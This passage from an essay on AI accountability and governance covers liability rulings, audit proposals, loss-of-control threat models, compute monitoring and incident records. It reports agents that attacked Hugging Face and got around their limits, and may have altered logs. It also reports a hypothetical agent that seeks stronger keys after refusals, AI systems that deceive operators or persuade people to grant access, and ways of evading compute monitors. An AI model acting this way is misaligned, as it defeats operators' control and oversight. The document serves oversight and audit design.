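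In Cox v. Sony, music companies sued Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were sharing copyrighted songs. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2026, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement was not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had unnecessarily closed off other forms of secondary liability.

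These rulings differ from the moral argument about neutral infrastructure on when a provider is responsible. Of the three chip providers in that argument, the one that sees only usage and payment is unlikely to be liable under either ruling. The one that receives a hospital's report and does nothing has broken a moral norm, but by analogy with Cox, its knowledge alone would not make it liable. Neither ruling would protect the provider that helps attackers split their work among accounts to avoid detection, because it has adapted its service to the attacks.

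The analogy has limits, because the Court was interpreting a terrorism statute in one case and copyright law in the other. A hospital could sue for negligence instead, although it would have to persuade a court that a chip provider owes a duty to strangers. European law gives more weight to knowledge. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that learns of illegal content or activity loses its protection from liability unless it acts quickly. A court can then consider the claim under national law, but the company is not automatically liable.

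It is unclear how much Taamneh and Cox would help a model's developer, because Twitter and Cox carried material that their users had made, whereas a model produces the text or command itself. A developer could argue that it offers the same model to everyone and that the user supplied the harmful purpose. This argument is more persuasive when a user deceives the model into helping than when agents attack a target that no user chose, as happened at Hugging Face. In the second case, there may be no human wrongdoer for the developer to have assisted, so a claimant would have to show that the developer itself was negligent or that its product was defective.

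## What oversight should examine and control

Courts usually look for the cause of a harm after it has happened, to decide who should pay. Regulators, auditors and companies also have to decide what to change before any harm occurs, and the best thing to change may not be the main cause.

### Choosing a point of control

Suppose a company loses eight storage volumes a year. Its coding agent deletes four, faulty scripts delete two and employees delete two by mistake. A better model would prevent three of the agent's four deletions. Narrower credentials would block three quarters of the deletions from every source, or six in total. The agent is the largest single source of losses, but the company should start with the credentials unless narrowing them would cost much more than improving the model.

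The model's developer can't change its customers' credentials, but it can improve the model, which would save 3,000 volumes a year if 1,000 customers have the same record. The best point of control therefore depends on who is choosing, as well as on how many kinds of harm share the condition.

Some conditions are also easier to observe than a system's propensities. An administrator can read in the settings what a credential allows, whereas estimating a propensity takes many trials. Sastry and colleagues recommend compute as a point of control partly because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can detect and count. This argument doesn't require chips to be the main cause of any harm. But because compute has so many uses, controlling it also affects harmless users, and Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale AI computing. That exemption would miss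 small specialised models, which can also be dangerous.

The possibility of catastrophic harm is a further reason to act on conditions early. A company can learn which cause matters most by comparing eight lost volumes, but nobody should wait for several catastrophes to make the same comparison.

### Auditing new affordances

A main recommendation of Sharkey and colleagues is to audit any decision to expand an AI system's affordances. The same model can do more harm with internet access than without it, so testing the model once is not enough. The recommendation covers new tools and scaffolding, release to more people, training on live interactions and the removal of guardrails. They also want developers to release systems in stages, perhaps starting with trusted researchers, with an audit before each stage.

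They propose five kinds of audit. In the case of the deleted database, each would look for something different:

| Audit | What it examines | A question about the deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | Capabilities and propensities | How often does the agent issue destructive commands? |
| Security audit | Theft, and access that nobody meant to give | Can the agent reach a stronger key? |
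| Deployment audit | Who gets access to which functions, and when | Does the agent need permission to delete volumes? |
| Training design audit | Data, training methods and access during training | Did training reward freeing space by any means? |
| Governance audit | Roles, incentives and records of decisions | Whose job was it to make backups? |

A deployment audit checks the access that people intend to give a system, so at PocketOS it would have missed the key that Crane left in a file. A security audit might have found the key.

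Applied literally, the recommendation would be unworkable for a company that connects its agents to new tools every week. Staff would probably stop reporting small changes if each one meant waiting for an auditor. Sharkey and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scaling audits to the system's capabilities and affordances. Letting a weak model read a calendar would need little scrutiny, while giving internet access to a model skilled at hacking would need a lot. Small additions can still accumulate, as marginal risks do when each new model is compared only with the previous one. An auditor should therefore compare a system's present access with what it had at the last full audit.

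Sharkey and colleagues argue that auditing for dangerous behaviour has little point without an enforceable plan for responding to a bad result, such as halting deployment or pausing training.

### Limiting access while propensities are uncertain

Stix and colleagues develop the same approach in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025). They focus on events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and the damage is serious on a national scale or worse. They class smaller failures, such as an agent deleting a company's database, as "deviation".

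Stix and colleagues find no agreement on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level, though developers would ideally know this. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what people can already specify: where a system works, what affordances it has and what permissions come with them.

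For each affordance, a deployer would ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. If the task does require it, the deployer would grant only the minimum permissions, then repeat this review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Settings such as critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research call for more caution because a malfunction could spread quickly. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

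They also raise two objections to their own proposal. Limits on access make a system less useful, so competing companies and governments will be tempted to relax them. And a more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access, or get around the limits on its own.

Stix and colleagues accept both objections. They reply that the limits can reduce the risk now and in the near future, but will probably not be enough later. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions. The malfunction could be an ordinary fault or misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended. They recommend trying to avoid this state while preparing for it with emergency plans, rules on acceptable deployments, testing and monitoring.

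They go on to argue that a society in this state should expect a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction and every change to it brings a new risk. This step is less secure. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a constant yearly chance of 1 per cent, the cumulative chance reaches 63 per cent after a century. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, starting from 1 per cent, the cumulative chance would stay below 2 per cent however long the period. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the danger grows. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

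The objection that a system can get around its limits has become stronger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around theirs. A deployer therefore has to check what capabilities the system can reach, as well as the access people have given it.

### What compute providers can see

Companies that rent out chips are well placed to enforce some rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes four roles for them: protecting models from theft, recording who used how much compute, verifying what customers report, and restricting customers who break the rules.

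Providers already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that this is probably enough to distinguish training from inference and to measure the compute involved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the measurement:

Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

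Suppose a customer runs 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If the customer splits the work equally between two providers, each sees about 0.7 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. The same paper therefore recommends that providers share information.

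Outsiders may be able to check some of this without relying on the provider's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that chips drew while idle, training models and running them. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and running models) flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise the training. This is a useful advance because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had reported that nobody had systematically tested how well workload classification withstands deliberate evasion.

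The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate it would raise about 1,000 a year, though a single alarm is weak evidence of the rate. The monitor can also fail without any sign if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitoring software is learning what permitted work looks like.

Even a provider that classified every workload correctly would learn little about outputs. Heim and colleagues note that a provider cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. An agent that attacks a hospital and one that schedules its appointments would both be classified as inference. A command that deletes customer data may take no more compute than one that deletes temporary files.

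*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check that a cluster ran only the workloads its operator had declared, but the method does not establish whether those workloads complied with the rules. Unusual amounts of inference might be a sign of misuse, such as searching large amounts of code for security flaws, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), it is uncertain whether such misuse would stand out from a provider's other traffic.

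Providers are therefore better at enforcing a decision than at working out whether an output was harmful. Once a court, a regulator or a victim with good evidence identifies an account, the provider can suspend it, slow its workloads or stop just one of them. This works less well when the AI developer owns the data centre, as some leading developers do, because it is then enforcing rules against itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, but an outside check would be more convincing.

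### Records for later attribution

Heim and colleagues also want providers to keep records so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer. Tracing the customer does not explain what happened inside the customer's system. For that, the deployer has to keep its own records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which model to rerun, and who else uses it |
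| Version and settings of the harness | Which checks applied to the request |
| Full prompt, with retrieved documents and saved memory | Whether a false or malicious text helped produce the output |
| Tool requests and their results | What the system emitted and what took effect |
| Permissions in force at the time | What the system was able and allowed to do |
| History of changes to permissions | Who widened the access, and whether the agent did so itself |

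Companies are most likely to overlook the last two. Suppose an agent deletes a volume on Tuesday, and an administrator restricts its credential on Wednesday. An investigator who reads the settings on Friday will see a credential that doesn't allow deletion. Without a dated history of changes, the investigator might look for a nonexistent flaw in the storage service. The company should also keep these records where its agents can't alter them, given what METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts.

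When many agents work together, the records also have to distinguish between copies of the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running agent and a log of what each one did and passed on to others. It also recommends deciding in advance who will answer for each part of the system, which would help prevent responsibility voids.

Identifiers are more useful if they also work outside the company. Chan and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier lets other parties tell whether they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains why existing credentials are a poor substitute. An access token may identify an agent to one website, but it doesn't link the agent's activity there to its activity elsewhere,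 or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If one agent defrauds ten shops, each may therefore see only a small, isolated loss.

The same connections create a privacy problem. A record that links an agent's activity across ten shops also shows what its owner bought. Prompts and tool results can contain medical details, passwords or a company's plans. A leak could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting, such as those that can transfer money. Chan and colleagues also discuss the power that such information could give to whoever collects it.

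Investigators can reduce these drawbacks by searching fewer records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an unidentified agent by placing a secret set of distinctive phrases in material that the agent will read. The investigator then asks AI vendors to search only their logs from around the time the agent read the phrases, so they don't have to search all their customers' conversations. But the method works only while the agent is still active, and it can't find an agent that runs on its owner's machines, because no vendor has a log.

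Heim and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for compute records, in which regulators could request summaries while the details stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. A deployer could likewise keep permission histories for years, since they contain little personal information, and delete most prompts after a few months. Some harms may come to light only after the prompts have been deleted. Longer retention is easier to justify for an agent that controls a power station than for one that books restaurants.

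### What outside auditors need

Records are of limited use if only the company under investigation can read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should be able to interview a developer's staff and see its non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and compute allocation. The amount of access would depend on the purpose of the audit and how much confidence it has to provide.

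Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

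They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because testing a model in isolation can miss risks from its hardware, its software or the way the company makes decisions. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from internal tests and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products would have covered neither the tests nor the model.

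An audit can also go out of date within days if someone changes a prompt or a permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions are no longer met. For an agent, the conditions should include the permissions it had during the audit.

More access is not equally useful for every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audit tasks while varying the auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the software that analysed the results. They scored two of the tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

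- **Measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently.** Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries usually helped more, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.
- **Detecting a developer that secretly submits the model's response to a different input.** With only the model's final predictions, the auditor scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Each layer of internal access tended to help, although the middle one added almost nothing.
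- **Detecting lies by language models.** With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it was 0.92. With both the larger sample and that layer, it was 0.98.

Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from their training. They were trained mainly on models that had been told to lie, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that an auditor could catch an agent that deceives its operators without being told to.

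These experiments used small classifiers and four openly available language models, and none of the tasks involved finding the cause of an incident. But the central result, that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, should also apply to incident investigations. To establish whether a credential allowed a deletion, an auditor needs the permission history, not the model's internals. To explain why the model acted as it did, the auditor may need reruns or training records.

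Goyal and colleagues point out that METR's investigators had little authority at OpenAI. They could not query the main model, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, but if it chooses the questions, it can decide whether an investigation looks at the model, the environment or the managers.

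### Repairing only one cause

After an incident, a company can fix the configuration but leave a harmful propensity in the model, or retrain the model but leave a carelessly granted permission in place.

An invented example shows when each mistake is worse. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one task out of 1,000, one server in ten has a credential that allows it, and there are no backups. In 100,000 tasks there will be about 100 such commands and ten losses. Better configuration would reduce the share of servers with a broad credential to one in 100. Retraining would reduce the rate of destructive commands to one in 10,000. Now suppose instead that the agent sometimes reacts to a refusal by looking for a stronger key, and finds and uses one in a fifth of the cases where its first command fails:

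| Repair | Losses if the agent stops when refused | Losses if it finds another key in a fifth of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 28 |
| Configuration only | 1 | About 21 |
| Retraining only | 1 | About 3 |
| Both | 0.1 | About 2 |

If the agent stops when refused, the two repairs work equally well. If it looks for another key, repairing just the credentials prevents a quarter of the losses, because the agent keeps finding ways around them. A more thorough repair would also remove the stray keys, but the company might not know where all of them are.

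The table counts only the agent's deletions, but a broad credential also leaves the server open to other threats, so the table makes retraining look better than it is. Retraining also takes longer than changing a setting, and tests may not show whether it has worked in situations the testers did not think of.

The mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. When a narrow credential blocks a destructive command, the refusal appears in the logs, so a company that reads them can see that the propensity is still there. A needlessly broad credential that no agent is misusing leaves no such trace, so the company has to review permissions to find it.

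The developer and the deployer are each prone to fixing only their own part of the problem. It usually makes sense to restrict access first, because that is quicker, and then to test the model under the original conditions in an isolated copy of the environment. If the model still issues the command, the deployer should tell the developer even though its own server is now safe, because other customers are running the same model.
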